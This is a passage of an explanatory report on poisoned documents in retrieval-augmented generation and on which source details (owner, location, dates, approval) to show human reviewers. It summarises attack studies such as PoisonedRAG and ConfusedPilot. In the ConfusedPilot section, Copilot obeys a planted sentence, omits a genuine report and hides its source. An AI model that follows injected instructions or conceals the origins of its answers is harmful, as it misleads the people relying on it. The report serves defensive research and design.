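# Showing human reviewers where an AI system's retrieved text came from

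## Retrieved text, poisoned documents and the people who review them

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), software fetches passages from a document store or the web and gives them to a language model as the basis for its answer. The model can then use information that was missing from its training data, such as recent events or a company's private files. Customer-support chatbots and search products such as Perplexity rely on RAG. However, anyone who can add a document to the store can influence the answers.

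Organisations often ask a person to review an AI system's output. The reviewer can judge whether a retrieved passage sounds right, or can check where it came from by looking at who owns the document, where it is stored and when someone last changed it.

### From document to answer

In an invented example, an employee of a kitchenware shop asks the staff chatbot how many days a customer has to return a faulty kettle. The current policy, which the customer-service department owns and last changed in March, allows 30 days.

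Software had done most of the work before she asked, loading the shop's documents and extracting their text. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists what loaders preserve besides the text: the web address, page number, section title and a timestamp. The list doesn't include a document's owner, so that detail can be missing from the loading step onward.

The software then cut each document into passages, which engineers call chunks, because the next component can take in only a limited amount of text at once, typically 512 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). *From Naive RAG to Deep Agentic Retrieval* (2026), an account of a system for regulatory documents, describes passages of 500 to 800 tokens, each labelled with the exhibit and the year of the case. Cutting makes later checking harder, because a qualifying clause can land in the neighbouring passage, and two editions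 of one text can end up side by side in the index. *Traceable Scholarship* (2026) argues that without page ranges, chapter paths and editions, citations offer "only weak sources, not reviewable evidence".

Next comes indexing. An embedding model turns every passage into a vector, a long list of numbers that stands for its meaning, and the software stores the vector beside the text. When the employee's question arrives, the system turns that into a vector too and scores each passage by how close the two lie:

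S(Q, T) = Sim(f_Q(Q), f_T(T))

Q is the question, T is a passage, f_Q and f_T are the encoders that produce their vectors, and Sim is a measure of closeness, such as the cosine of the angle between the vectors. The system retrieves the k passages with the highest scores, where k is often five. The formula has no term for who wrote a passage or when. Developers can include some of this information by embedding it with the text. The baseline index in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) held raw paragraphs that didn't identify the paper they came from. When each paper's title was added to its paragraphs, the system retrieved much more of the right evidence.

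Software then joins the chosen passages, the question and some instructions into one prompt. This prompt usually omits each passage's owner, location and date, even if the store still holds them. LangChain, a popular software library for building such systems, has a function called *create_stuff_documents_chain* that by default includes only the text of each passage; other details enter the prompt only if the developer names them. The application can still fetch these details from the store and show them on a screen, if someone recorded them. Some stores hold few such details. For example, the ordinary RAG system used as the baseline in *LARAG* (2026) keeps a file path and a passage number.

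Last, the model writes its answer, "30 days". Beside it there may be a citation, which is a link or reference to a document. A citation gives much less information than a source record, which keeps details about a passage's origin, such as its owner, location, dates and content hash (a short fingerprint computed from the text, which changes when the text does). These details describe the passage's provenance, meaning where it came from and what has happened to it since.

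Putting the source record into a model's prompt does not ensure that the model, or anyone else, will weigh it. *Metadata, Structure, or Strategy?* (2026) reports that adding source details improved results on one set of questions and worsened them on another, and that neither change came with any explicit use of the details. Inverting every confidence score attached to the material left accuracy unchanged across 3,000 questions.

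### False content, hidden instructions and honest mistakes

A poisoned document is one that someone has planted or altered so that a system retrieving it gives a false answer or takes a harmful action.

The simpler way is to add false content. Someone adds a page to the shop's files that gives a false return period of 90 days, the system retrieves it, and the model repeats the figure. The model is working as its designers intended, because it is meant to answer from the retrieved text.

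The other way is indirect prompt injection, in which the model follows instructions hidden in retrieved text as if its user had given them. A product review of the kettle might contain a line that tells the chatbot to approve any refund. In *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026) attribute the weakness to models receiving the operator's rules, the retrieved documents and the user's message as one stream of tokens, with no mechanism at run time to separate instructions from data. An attacker can plant instructions in a review, a support ticket or an indexed web page without ever using the chatbot, and one such document reaches every user whose question retrieves it.

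The injected line may also be invisible to a person. *Needle-in-RAG* (2026) describes attacks that exploit quirks in how software parses and displays a file, so that hidden text remains when the file is loaded but doesn't appear on the page. A reviewer who checks the page therefore won't see all the text the model receives.

Many retrieved passages look poisoned but are not. Suppose the shop's document store also holds the 2023 return policy (14 days), a draft that management never approved (45 days), and a page on which a new supplier promises a two-year guarantee. All three contradict the current policy, but nobody planted them. The supplier's page may well be correct, but it is an unfamiliar input, meaning retrieved text from a source, author or period that the system and its reviewers have not relied on before.

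Each case needs a different response: someone should investigate and delete the planted page, archive the 2023 policy, label the draft, and call the supplier. But the texts differ only in a number, and a fluent forgery is hard to spot by reading it. A date would identify the old policy, and a status field would identify the draft. *Improving Contextual Retrieval for Long Documents using Semantic Chunking and Hybrid Retrieval* (2026) applies the same idea to machines, where timestamps and authorship help to stop obsolete information from spreading.

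### When poisoning succeeds

*PoisonedRAG* (Zou, Geng and colleagues, 2024) is the best-known early demonstration with false content. The attacker picks a question and a false answer, then plants texts in the document store without being able to read the store or query the model. Each text has two parts. The first gets the text retrieved, and in the simplest version it is the question itself, since nothing resembles a question more closely. The second is about thirty words supporting the false answer, which GPT-4 wrote in about two attempts on average. When asked for the release date of the iPhone SE, which was March 31, 2016, a system with such a text in its store answered April 15, 2015.

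The attack planted five texts per targeted question in collections of 2.7 to 8.8 million texts. Google's PaLM 2 then gave the false answer to between 91% and 99% of those questions, depending on the collection. The abstract reports a round figure of 90%.

That figure is easy to misread because the model received almost nothing but poisoned text. The attacker had planted five passages, and the system retrieved nearly all of them among the five it passed to the model. The prompt included an instruction to answer from the context but no source details. Neither a person nor a model could have found the error by comparing the passages. When Zou and colleagues varied the mixture, the attack succeeded for 44% to 54% of questions with one planted text among the five passages, and for 99% to 100% when all five were planted.

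A single poisoned text is probably a more realistic threat than several. *DenialRAG* (2026) argues that an attacker may manage to edit one public paragraph, publish one page or change one entry in an internal knowledge base, but will seldom control several coordinated documents. The poisoned text in its attack names the correct answer, rejects it and gives a reason, so a reviewer who knows the correct answer will also read an argument against it.

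Dahal and Xiong (2026), in *Prevented is Not Protected*, re-ran the PoisonedRAG attack on 100 questions from each of two collections and checked whether replies endorsed the false answer or only mentioned it. With one planted passage per question, the false answer appeared in 60% of replies on one collection and 64% on the other, but some of those replies mentioned it only to doubt it. A second model, acting as judge, found that 35% and 42% endorsed it. The judge was often uncertain, but when it and the human checkers both gave a firm verdict on endorsement, they agreed in 64 of 69 cases. With five planted passages, the false answer appeared in 96% and 92% of replies, and in almost every successful case a single planted passage was enough to reproduce it.

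| Planted passages among those retrieved | PoisonedRAG, false answer given | Dahal and Xiong, false answer appears | Dahal and Xiong, false answer endorsed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 44–54% | 60–64% | 35–42% |
| Five | 99–100% | 92–96% | – |

*The PoisonedRAG column fixes how many of the five retrieved passages are planted. Dahal and Xiong fixed how many passages the attacker planted per question.*

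Their results on automatic defences help explain why someone might still want a human reviewer. Two detectors that look for odd patterns in retrieval scores caught 59 of 60 successful attacks on one collection with one planted passage, but none of 96 with five. Adding an instruction to be cautious about unreliable evidence made things worse, raising endorsement from 35% to 61%. A version of TrustRAG, which filters suspicious passages and then resolves conflicts, cut endorsement to 11%, but its effect on ordinary questions remained unclear.

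A system's design also affects how vulnerable it is to poisoning. Pereira, Maia and colleagues (2026), in *Influence Factors on RAG Poisoning*, tested 432 configurations. Keyword-only retrieval returned the most poisoned text, and a retriever that follows links between documents lowered the chance of retrieving any by about 17 percentage points. Passing five passages to the model instead of two raised that chance by about 9 points. The attack's success rate differed by about 17 points between the two answering models, and the more vulnerable model was also less inclined to decline to answer. A second, clean copy of the database helped somewhat, while passage length made hardly any difference.

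Retrieving more passages can still weaken an attack if the amount of poisoned text stays fixed. When Zou and colleagues retrieved fifty passages instead of five, the attack's success rate on one collection fell to 41%, which is high given that only a tenth of the text was poisoned.

For a reviewer, it matters whether genuine evidence is retrieved along with the poisoned text. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) measured retrieval, not answers. On a collection of scientific claims, every attacked query retrieved poisoned text, and 54.7% also retrieved genuine evidence. A reviewer who opened the passages would therefore find a contradiction in a little over half of these cases. In the rest, any warning would have to come from outside the passages.

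All of these tests used models much weaker than the strongest of 2026, and mostly short factual questions, so the percentages may not apply to current products. The finding that results depend on how much of the retrieved text is poisoned seems more reliable, because it appeared in separate experiments with different models.

### Who reviews, and what they can see

A reviewer here is a person who must accept, correct or reject an AI system's answer or proposed action, or the passages it is based on. People in three different roles do this, and they see different information.

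The user reading an answer has the least information to judge it by: the answer itself, perhaps a citation, and what she already knows about the subject. She can accept the answer, open the cited document, ask a colleague or report a fault. The answer's tone will not help her much. *Evaluating RAG Reliability under Clean, Misleading, and Mixed Retrieval* (2026) found that models tended to state wrong answers with more confidence when the retrieved text was misleading. If she accepts a wrong answer, the harm may be limited to one customer.

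An employee has a more complicated task when approving the actions of an agent, a system in which the model also does things such as issuing the refund. *SoK* (Mishra, Niroula and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the older design, which retrieves once and then answers, with one in which the model decides when to search, what to search for, which tools to call and when to stop. The passage that changed the agent's plan may have been retrieved several steps before the employee is asked for approval. The employee sees the proposed action and perhaps the model's explanation of it, but the model may have written that explanation after following an injected instruction. The employee can approve, refuse or ask what the action is based on, and a mistaken approval can send money or delete files.

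The curator, who admits documents to the store, sees each document whole before software cuts it up, along with the account that submitted it and the folder or site it came from. She can refuse it, hold it back, label it as a draft or give it an expiry date, and her decision covers every later user. But she doesn't know which questions users will ask, and planted texts are usually retrieved only for the questions they target. Zou and colleagues found that theirs surfaced for only 0.3% to 0.9% of other questions, so a curator who tests the store with a few ordinary queries will almost certainly miss them. She often learns of the problem from a user's complaint. *Who Taught the Lie?* (2025) offers a method that scores stored documents by their likely responsibility for a reported wrong answer. The programme committee that accepted the paper noted that an attacker might stage false complaints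 to get sound documents removed.

The source record could serve all three. An experiment could test whether reviewers who see it catch more bad passages than reviewers who see only the text. Two groups would judge the same mixture of sound and poisoned passages in the same amount of time, and one group would also see each passage's owner, location and date. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) includes a user study, but its eight participants rated how useful they found stretches of supporting text when validating answers. In that study, "provenance" meant the sentences an answer rests on and did not include an owner or date.

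There are decent reasons to expect that showing reviewers a record of where text came from would help them catch poisoned documents. The record contains facts that the text lacks, and an attacker who can write a convincing paragraph may be unable to make it come from the customer-service department. But text that an attacker adds to a Wikipedia article still carries Wikipedia's address, and a document planted by a dishonest employee has a real owner, so in both cases part of the record would wrongly reassure the reviewer. A reviewer with forty requests waiting may also never look at the record.

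## Choosing which source details to show

A document store can hold dozens of details about each file, but a reviewer has time to check only a few. A detail is worth showing if it helps expose some kind of bad passage, takes effort for an attacker to fake, and rarely makes a sound document look suspicious. Most details don't meet all three criteria.

How hard a value is to fake depends mainly on where it comes from. Anyone can type an author's name into a Word file's properties. The storage system separately logs the account that uploaded the file, and an attacker would need access to someone else's account to change that. Either value might appear on the reviewer's screen under the label "author". Experiments such as PoisonedRAG gave the model bare text, so they don't show which details would stay reliable in an attack. Designers have to rank the details by reasoning about how each value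 is produced.

### Owner, last editor and editing rights

The owner is the person or department responsible for keeping a document correct, who may not be its author or uploader. Showing the owner helps reviewers spot documents from the wrong part of an organisation. In the invented kitchenware shop, customer service owns the current return policy, while the planted page promising 90 days might belong to a temporary warehouse account. Reviewers would also notice the new supplier's unfamiliar name, which would remind them that the supplier has a financial interest in its own guarantee.

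If the store assigns ownership from the login, an attacker who wants to pass as customer service needs a stolen password or an accomplice in that department. If the software instead copies the owner's name from the file, the attacker only has to write "customer service" there.

Reliable documents can also lose their owners. When an employee leaves, the document store may list a closed account or no owner for her files, and an administrator who moves files to a new system can end up listed as the owner of thousands of them. Recording a department instead of a person avoids much of this problem. Displaying "owner left in June" instead of a blank also helps, because a blank could equally mean that nobody ever took responsibility for the document.

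Showing a document's owner doesn't reveal that someone has altered it. If an attacker changes 30 days to 90 in the real policy, customer service still owns it. The last editor's name could expose the change, provided the account belongs to someone with no reason to edit the policy. That name is hard to fake if the store takes it from the login, but the attacker can wait until a colleague corrects a spelling mistake further down the page and her name replaces the attacker's. Programmers use *git blame* to see who last changed each line of a file. If a document system kept the same information for each passage, the spelling correction wouldn't replace the name attached to the altered passage.

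Assistants, translators and formatting tools also leave unexpected names on legitimate documents, so the last editor is worth a reviewer's attention mainly when that editor's account is outside the document owner's department.

Editing rights show how exposed a document is to tampering, which helps reviewers interpret the other source details. A reviewer has more reason to trust a folder that four people can edit than one that 600 people can edit, even if both have "policies" in their name. But editing rights can't distinguish a planted edit from a sound page in the same staff wiki, because both pages have the same permissions, and an attacker can edit an open page without faking them. Many open pages are also accurate, so a warning on every one would soon become a nuisance.

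### Location

The location is the folder, internal site or web domain where the system found the document. It helps reviewers spot text in the wrong place, such as a return policy in a folder for customer uploads. It also identifies drafts, archived files and product reviews if the organisation stores them separately. Someone who can write only to the uploads folder can't put a page among the policies, but location would add very little in a shop where every employee can write to every folder.

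An attacker has cheaper options on the web. Registering a domain that resembles a supplier's name costs a few dollars. Posting on a site that accepts contributions is usually free, and the post appears under the site's genuine address.

An attacker can also buy a domain its owner has let lapse. In a joint information sheet, the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025), the US National Security Agency and four other agencies estimate that roughly $1,000 often buys enough control of a large web dataset to poison it, and that $60 can be enough for COYO-700M, an image collection. Developers use those datasets to train models, but a RAG system that revisits its sources would also fetch the new owner's pages. The reviewer would see an address the organisation had relied on for years.

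The agencies recommend that whoever compiles such a dataset attach a hash to each item, so that a later download fails the check if the content has changed. This works less well for a document store, which needs to accept legitimate updates. The shop can't tell from a changed hash whether its supplier has revised a guarantee or lost control of the website.

Harmless events, such as a company moving to a new domain after a rebrand or someone tidying a shared drive, can change hundreds of document locations. If the system treats every new address as a new source, a sound document will look unfamiliar until reviewers get used to its new address.

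### When the text was true, when it changed and when the system copied it

If an interface shows one date labelled only "date", the reviewer has to guess whether the text was written, indexed or put into effect then. Suppose customer service finished a shop's new return policy on 12 March 2026, the RAG system copied it into the index on 15 March, and the new terms applied from 1 April. An employee who asked about a return on 20 March would be given the 30-day limit from the newest document, although the old 14-day limit was still in force. This could happen without anyone poisoning the index, and the writing and indexing dates would both make the passage look up to date.

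That employee needed the effective date, which is the date from which the content holds. Showing it helps reviewers catch honest mistakes, such as using a superseded policy or treating an announced future change as current. It does little to expose attacks, because the date usually appears only in the document's own text, where an attacker can write any date. Many sound pages have no effective date, such as instructions for descaling a kettle, which can stay correct for ten years.

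The modification date shows when a file last changed. Reviewers can use it to spot newly planted pages, recent changes and old documents that nobody has maintained. The date is easy to fake if the system reads it from the file, because the *touch* command on Linux and macOS can set it to any day. The "last updated" line on a web page is ordinary text, so it can be faked too. An attacker can also plant a page with its real date and wait a few months until it no longer looks new. The storage system's own log of when the file arrived is much harder to backdate.

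Bulk migrations are the main harmless cause of misleading modification dates, because moving files to a new system can make them all look modified on the same day. In an invented example, a system retrieves 1,000 passages in a week, five of them poisoned. Four of the poisoned passages and 50 of the sound ones come from files that changed within the past seven days. A reviewer who read only those 54 would find four of the five, or about one poisoned passage in every 14 she read. The shop then moves its files to a new server on Saturday, and every file takes that date. The date no longer narrows her search, so she would have to read all 1,000 passages to find the poisoned ones.

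The simplest remedy is to copy the earlier dates from the old server. If those dates are lost, the software can count how many files changed in the same hour and show a note such as "moved with 6,200 other files". The same note would appear on a document that an attacker edited during the move, so investigators still need the raw date.

The creation date could expose a "2023 policy" that someone created last week, but ordinary copying can reset it. Windows, for example, gives a copied file a new creation date and keeps its modification date, so the copy appears to have been modified before it was created. Uploading an archive again has much the same effect. If the system takes the creation date from the file, an attacker can fake it as easily as the modification date.

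The indexing date comes from the operator's software, and an attacker can influence it only by choosing when to plant the text. This makes it one of the better details to show for web pages, where the site controls every other date. The system should keep the date it first indexed a text, because rebuilding the index for a new embedding model would otherwise make every passage look new. Even this date can mislead if the software matches texts by hash, because correcting one comma changes an old page's hash and makes the page look new.

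Comparing the indexing date with the modification date gives another clue, the age of the text when the system copied it:

age at indexing = date indexed − date changed

The joint information sheet describes an attack in which this age would be very short. Wikipedia publishes copies of its articles twice a month, at known times. A vandal can edit an article just before it is copied, and the false text stays in the copy even after volunteers remove it from the live page. The agencies cite an analysis estimating that attackers could have poisoned up to 6.5% of Wikipedia this way. They propose randomising the order in which articles are copied, or freezing edits until someone has reviewed them. Either would require an attacker to keep the false text on the page for longer.

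A reviewer could apply the same reasoning to a passage by checking how long it had been online when the system copied it. Text that had been on a busy public page for three years has had far more readers who might have corrected it than text that had been there for forty minutes. News and fresh announcements are exceptions, because it is normal for them to be recent. The measure is also useless in a store that indexes each file as soon as someone saves it, because all the text is then only minutes old when it is copied.

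If the source has changed since the system indexed it, a reviewer who follows the citation will read a different text from the one the model received. The screen should show a warning, because she might otherwise conclude that the model invented its answer.

### Version, approval and past use

A version number or approval status lets reviewers tell the 45-day draft from the policy that management adopted. In an organisation where every real policy goes through approval, it also exposes a planted page. An attacker can easily put "APPROVED" in a file name, but to get that status from an approval system, they would have to deceive the approver or use the approver's account.

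However, an approval status can remain after the approved text has changed. If someone edits an approved policy and the system keeps the status, the altered figure of 90 days appears as approved by management. A system that withdraws approval after every edit avoids this, but then correcting a spelling mistake turns a sound policy back into a draft. Signed records can tie an approval to the exact text. Many useful documents, such as repair notes and meeting minutes, never go through approval, so a missing status is informative only for the kinds of document that normally have one.

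The most direct measure of unfamiliarity is how often the system has used a source before. The count would be zero for both the new supplier's page and a newly planted page. Because planted pages are rarely retrieved for questions they don't target, their counts could stay low for a long time. An attacker with access to the chatbot can raise the count by repeatedly asking the targeted question. Counting only answers that a reviewer has accepted slows this down, although some accepted answers will be wrong.

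Some sound documents are rarely used, such as the terms for a discontinued toaster, and every new policy starts with a count of zero. A high count of earlier uses can also be misleading, because a popular page keeps its count after a hostile edit. If the count covered Wikipedia as a whole, it would be in the thousands even for an article that had been vandalized that morning. The count is safer if it restarts whenever the text changes.

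### What Amazon and Google supply

AWS's *Document metadata* covers Amazon Quick, a product with a chat function that answers from a company's files. For files in Amazon's S3 storage, the customer can write a metadata file for each document, with optional fields for authors, category, creation date, date of last update, address, version and number of views. The customer supplies these values, so the date of last update is whatever a person or script entered.

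If the customer fills in the address field in the metadata file, the citation in the chat opens that address. Otherwise, it downloads the source file itself. Someone able to write the metadata file could therefore plant a page promising 90 days and have its citation open the shop's genuine policy. A reviewer who read the policy would notice the mismatch, but one who only glanced at the link would be reassured.

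Google's RAG Engine is a service for developers who build their own systems. According to Google Cloud's *Retrieval and generation output of RAG Engine*, it returns an address, a display name, the text and a score for each retrieved passage. The address is the original location if the file came from Google Drive or Google Cloud Storage. If the file was uploaded directly, the address is only the display name, so an attacker who uploads "customer-service-returns-policy.pdf" would supply the location as well as the text.

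| Detail | Amazon Quick: the customer can supply | Google RAG Engine: returned with a passage |
|---|---|---|
| Owner | Authors only | – |
| Last editor | – | – |
| Location | Address | Address, or display name for an upload |
| Creation and modification dates | Both | – |
| Indexing date | – | – |
| Version | Yes | – |
| Approval status | No separate field | – |
| Who can edit | – | – |
| Past use | Number of views | – |

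*Amazon's column lists what can go into the system, and Google's lists what comes out.*

Reviewers using Amazon's product may see fewer source details than the table suggests, because the address is the only one of these fields that AWS connects with the citations users see. Quick also accepts an access list, but this controls who can reach a document through the product and doesn't show who can change the file. A developer using Google's service can recover some of the missing details by following the address back to Google Drive, which records a file's modification date and last editor, but an uploaded file has no address to follow.

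Reviewers could easily mistake Google's scores for source details, so a designer should display the scores apart from the owner and date. In Google's managed database, the retrieval score is a cosine distance, so a smaller number means a closer match, and a reviewer who took 0.61 for a 61% match would be reading it backwards. When the service also writes the answer, it returns a confidence score between 0 and 1 for how well a passage supports a sentence, and omits passages below 0.6. A planted passage that plainly states the false answer is likely to score well because it was written to support that answer.

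### What official guidance asks for

Official guidance is mostly about recording provenance. It has very little to offer a designer who wants to know what a reviewer should see.

*AI Data Security* (2025), the joint sheet that discusses expired domains, comes from the NSA, the FBI, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. The agencies advise organisations to trace where data originated, log its path through the AI system, and record every change in a signed ledger whose entries cannot be deleted or rewritten. They also want anyone who revises the data to sign the revision. They assign many of the checks to "data consumers", defined as technical staff such as data scientists and engineers. None of their recommendations covers showing an employee the owner or date of a passage used in an answer.

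The agencies come closest when they recommend content credentials, which are signed details about a media file's origin and editing. They add that these credentials provide context but can't establish whether the content is true. Every detail in a source record has the same limit.

The Australian Cyber Security Centre and its partners recommend filling gaps in metadata from reference data and trusted third parties. This may help an engineer preparing a training set, but it could hide a clue from a reviewer, because a missing owner may be the only sign that a page came from outside. A display should mark any value that someone filled in later and show "not recorded" where a value is missing.

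The agencies also suggest that slow changes in a system's input statistics and performance point to ordinary drift, while abrupt changes make an attack more likely. This rule can mislead when applied to single documents, because a migration is abrupt but harmless, while a hostile edit may alter only one number. The agencies mention a merger as an ordinary event whose new access patterns software might wrongly flag as a security threat. A merger would also change the owner, editor and location fields all at once.

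Supply-chain guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) and partners in seven other countries, updated in March 2026, likewise concentrates on recording and control. The agencies recommend using reputable suppliers and quarantining outside data for testing before admitting it. They point out that hashes and signatures only confirm that data matches what the source published, so they won't reveal anything an attacker changed before publication. The agencies say better tracking of a dataset's whole history is still in development, and they don't recommend showing that history to the people who check an AI system's answers.

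The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit known for its ranked lists of software risks, covers retrieval in its list for language models, under *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses*. The entry recommends accepting data only from verified sources, tagging it to control access, auditing the data store for hidden code and poisoning, and keeping unalterable logs of what the system retrieves. An investigator could use those logs to find which passage led to a bad refund, but a reviewer deciding whether to approve the refund would not normally see them.

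OWASP (2026) released a new edition of the list in August. Invicti, a security company, reports that the retrieval entry fell from eighth place to ninth with its scope unchanged.

The list for agents, which OWASP (2025) launched in December 2025, deals more directly with human review. Its ninth entry, "Human-Agent Trust Exploitation", covers people who approve a harmful action because the agent explained it convincingly. PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI09*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, includes content provenance among the defences, along with human confirmation, unalterable logs and visual cues that distinguish high-impact actions. But these cues concern the action, so an employee might learn that a refund is unusually large without learning that the idea came from a product review. An organisation could also meet the provenance item by recording sources in a log that the employee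 never opens.

Another approach is to turn source details into a score. *Data Provenance*, part of a security guide from the American research organisation RAND, lists possible signals, including citation counts, institutional affiliation, authorship, file metadata and hashes. RAND takes much of the list from companies' own pages, so it is more useful as a source of ideas than as evidence that they work. A score can help software filter documents, but it is less useful to a reviewer, who can't tell from a low score whether the author is unknown or the document is just old, and would respond differently in each case.

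### A ranking for the reviewer's screen

For a company's internal documents, the owner, location, modification date and approval status are the strongest candidates for permanent display. The modification date is worth showing even though it is easy to fake, because an ordinary company probably has many more outdated documents than poisoned ones. The owner and location protect better against an attacker, provided they come from the document store's own records.

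Web pages need different details because their owner is often unknown and the site controls the dates it displays. The domain and the date the system first recorded the text are more useful. A curator deciding whether to admit a document has no past use to review, so her screen should show the submitting account instead.

Several details matter only occasionally. For example, the last person to edit a policy is usually in the department that owns it, so a reviewer usually gains nothing from reading the name. The software can keep such details one click away and show them when something is unusual, as in the last column.

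| Place | Detail | What to show | When to move it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always visible | Owner | Department from the store's records, or "not recorded" | Behind a click for web pages with no known owner |
| Always visible | Location | Main folder or web domain, with a short note if anyone can edit it | – |
| Always visible | Modification date | "Text changed on", using the date from before any migration | Behind a click if only the migration date survives |
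| Always visible | Approval status and effective date | Draft, approved or superseded, from the approval system | Omit for documents that never need approval |
| One click away | Last editor | Account and department | Forward if the editor is outside the owner's department |
| One click away | Date first indexed | "First seen on" | Forward for web pages and recent arrivals |
| One click away | Past use | Accepted answers that relied on the current text | Forward if there are none |
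| One click away | Who can edit | Number of people, then their names | Forward if the number has just risen sharply |
| For investigators | Creation date | Raw value, with where it came from | – |
| For investigators | Latest indexing date | Raw value | Forward as a warning if the source has changed since |
| For investigators | Content hash and retrieval log | Full record | – |
| For investigators | Retrieval and confidence scores | Raw values, with an explanation of the scale | – |

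## Recording source details so that a document cannot change or hide them

A reviewer can rely on an owner's name or a date only if an attacker's document can't alter or remove it. Many products don't guarantee this, because the language model writes the citation as part of its answer, after reading any text the attacker planted. The reviewer never sees the document store's records, even though they may be accurate.

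### Alice's sales report and Eve's

RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *ConfusedPilot*, demonstrated the problem on Copilot for Microsoft 365, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their company's files. Their attacker is an employee who can save a file and share it with colleagues, but can't edit anyone else's files or change the model or the question.

The fictional company sells fleece jackets in a region called Whoville. Alice, the regional sales manager, reports fourth-quarter sales of $11.1 million, $14.1 million and $25.3 million in three districts, all up on the previous quarter, and recommends expanding. Eve, who works under her, saves a second report with almost the same title. Her figures are $1.1 million, $4.1 million and $5.3 million, all down, and she writes that the company is closing its operations there. Bob, the executive who will decide, asks Copilot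 how the jackets are selling.

At first, Eve's attack fails. Copilot describes both reports, names both authors and links to both files, so Bob can see that the reports conflict. RoyChowdhury and colleagues assume that he would become suspicious and that someone would question Eve, but they didn't test this on people.

Eve then adds a sentence claiming that her report takes precedence over every other document, and Copilot gives only her figures. The system still retrieves Alice's report and includes it in the prompt, but the model follows Eve's sentence and leaves Alice's report out of its answer. The sentence works at the beginning, middle or end of Eve's file. Bob still gets a link to that file, so he could find out who wrote it.

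To keep Copilot from linking to her report, Eve adds a privacy reason for not citing it, and the link disappears. Bob can't tell the source of the figures and may assume they came from the model's training data. When Eve also marks her file as confidential, Copilot declines to answer, even though nobody had restricted Alice's report.

In another case, Eve shares the false report without planting any instructions, waits for Copilot to index it, and then deletes it. Copilot continues to answer from its indexed copy, with a link that leads to an error page. The answer also names Alice as the author of Eve's figures. This may be a slip in the paper, because its sample conversations contain other mismatched figures and link labels. But a model that writes attributions as ordinary prose could make the same mistake.

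RoyChowdhury and colleagues measured how quickly the attacks worked, but not how often they succeeded. With 100 genuine documents on the topic and one malicious one, Copilot began ignoring the genuine documents after 74 seconds. With 500 genuine and 50 malicious documents, it took 406 seconds. The deleted report affected answers for only about 42 seconds, or 74 seconds if Eve removed the false text but kept the file.

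The false figures can last much longer if Bob saves Copilot's answer in a new document, which Copilot may later retrieve for someone else. The source record would correctly list Bob as the document's owner, but this would give Eve's figures the authority of a senior executive.

Copilot has changed since 2024. Microsoft reported in 2026 that it filters known injection patterns and separates users' instructions from external content, and that it could no longer reproduce several previously reported behaviours. It didn't say whether these included the ConfusedPilot cases, and nobody appears to have published a retest. The 2024 results are therefore better evidence about a type of design than about the current product.

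### Taking the record from the document store

It is safer for the application to take the source record from the document store and display it itself, because then the model doesn't write the record and can't leave it out.

When the software indexes a document, it should extract the text and also get the owner, location, dates and approval status from the document store, saving these details in separate fields. It should never fill these fields from the document's text, because an attacker can name any owner there.

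Before computing any hashes, the software should remove invisible characters and hidden layers, so that the stored text matches what a person can read. Patil (2026), in *RAGShield*, a proposed defence for government question-answering services, measures how much of a document this cleaning removes:

hidden share = 1 − (length after cleaning ÷ length before cleaning)

RAGShield flags a document if the share exceeds 5% and blocks it above 20%. A hidden instruction of 60 characters in a 3,000-character page would make up only 2%, so RAGShield would neither flag nor block the page, but the cleaning should still remove the instruction.

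The software then cuts the text into passages, computes a hash of each passage and attaches a copy of the source record to it. The operator can also sign the record with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can then detect later changes to any signed field.

However, a valid signature doesn't show that the record belongs to the passage it is attached to. In *RAGtrap*, a 2026 student-workshop paper on recovering from poisoning, Kapelinski and Kreutz point out that a record moved to a different text still passes the signature check. Someone with access to the index could attach the return policy's genuine record to a poisoned passage. To catch this, the software must recompute the passage's hash and compare it with the hash in the signed record.

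The application should make this comparison every time it retrieves a passage, and check the store to see whether the original still exists and whether it has changed since indexing. RoyChowdhury and colleagues explain that systems like Copilot update their indexes at intervals because constant updating takes computing power and slows down answers. Checking only the five documents behind one answer should take much less computing power, and it would have revealed that Eve's report had been deleted. If the store doesn't respond, the application should show that it couldn't check the source.

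Finally, the application displays the records of all the retrieved passages in a part of the screen that the model can't write to. Without this separation, planted text could make the model end its answer with a convincing imitation of the source list. The screen should also label a document's title as a title, so that reviewers don't mistake the word "approved" in it for an approval status.

| What Eve does | What Copilot's answer contained | What the application could list |
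|---|---|---|
| Saves a false report | Both reports, with authors and links | Both reports and their owners |
| Claims precedence | Eve's report only | Both reports and their owners |
| Also asks for no citation | Eve's figures with no source | Both reports and their owners |
| Also claims confidentiality | A refusal | Both reports, if Bob may see them |
| Deletes the false report | Eve's figures and a dead link | Eve's report, marked "deleted" |

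*The last column is a prediction. It assumes that the system retrieves both reports while both exist.*

A list of retrieved passages doesn't show which of them the answer relied on. The model can put a passage number after each claim, and the application can use that number to look up the passage's owner and location. Because the model may give the wrong number or leave one out, the reviewer still needs access to the whole list. If an agent searches repeatedly before proposing a refund, the list should include the passages from every search.

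The application could also save the list of sources with any document it helps to create. Anyone who opened Bob's new document could then see that the figures came from Eve's report. This wouldn't work if Bob copied the answer by hand into an email.

### Requiring a citation for every sentence

A simpler measure lets the model write the citations but rejects any sentence without one. Guo and Wei (2026), in *Hidden-in-Plain-Text*, tested this as one of three defences in OpenRAG-Soc, a benchmark built from 6,200 pages that resemble social-media posts. The attacks put instructions in places such as invisible text and image descriptions. The benchmark's software has the model rewrite each uncited sentence instead of withholding the answer.

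With no defences, the models followed planted instructions for 24.9% of questions. Removing hidden page elements alone reduced this to 13.1%, and cleaning up deceptive characters alone reduced it to 21.3%. Combining both measures with the citation rule reduced it to 4.7%. On a separate collection of real blogs, product documents and forums, attackers who adapted their wording succeeded 5.4% of the time against all three defences.

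Guo and Wei don't give an overall figure for the citation rule on its own. The rule was the most useful defence against instructions in visible text, cutting their success rate by 78%. Such instructions accounted for about half of the attacks that still got through.

The rule would make it harder for Eve to remove the citation to her report, but it wouldn't stop her from suppressing Alice's. Every sentence in Copilot's answer could cite Eve's file and still satisfy the rule. The rule is therefore a useful addition to a source list from the document store, but it can't replace one.

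### Document text that imitates metadata

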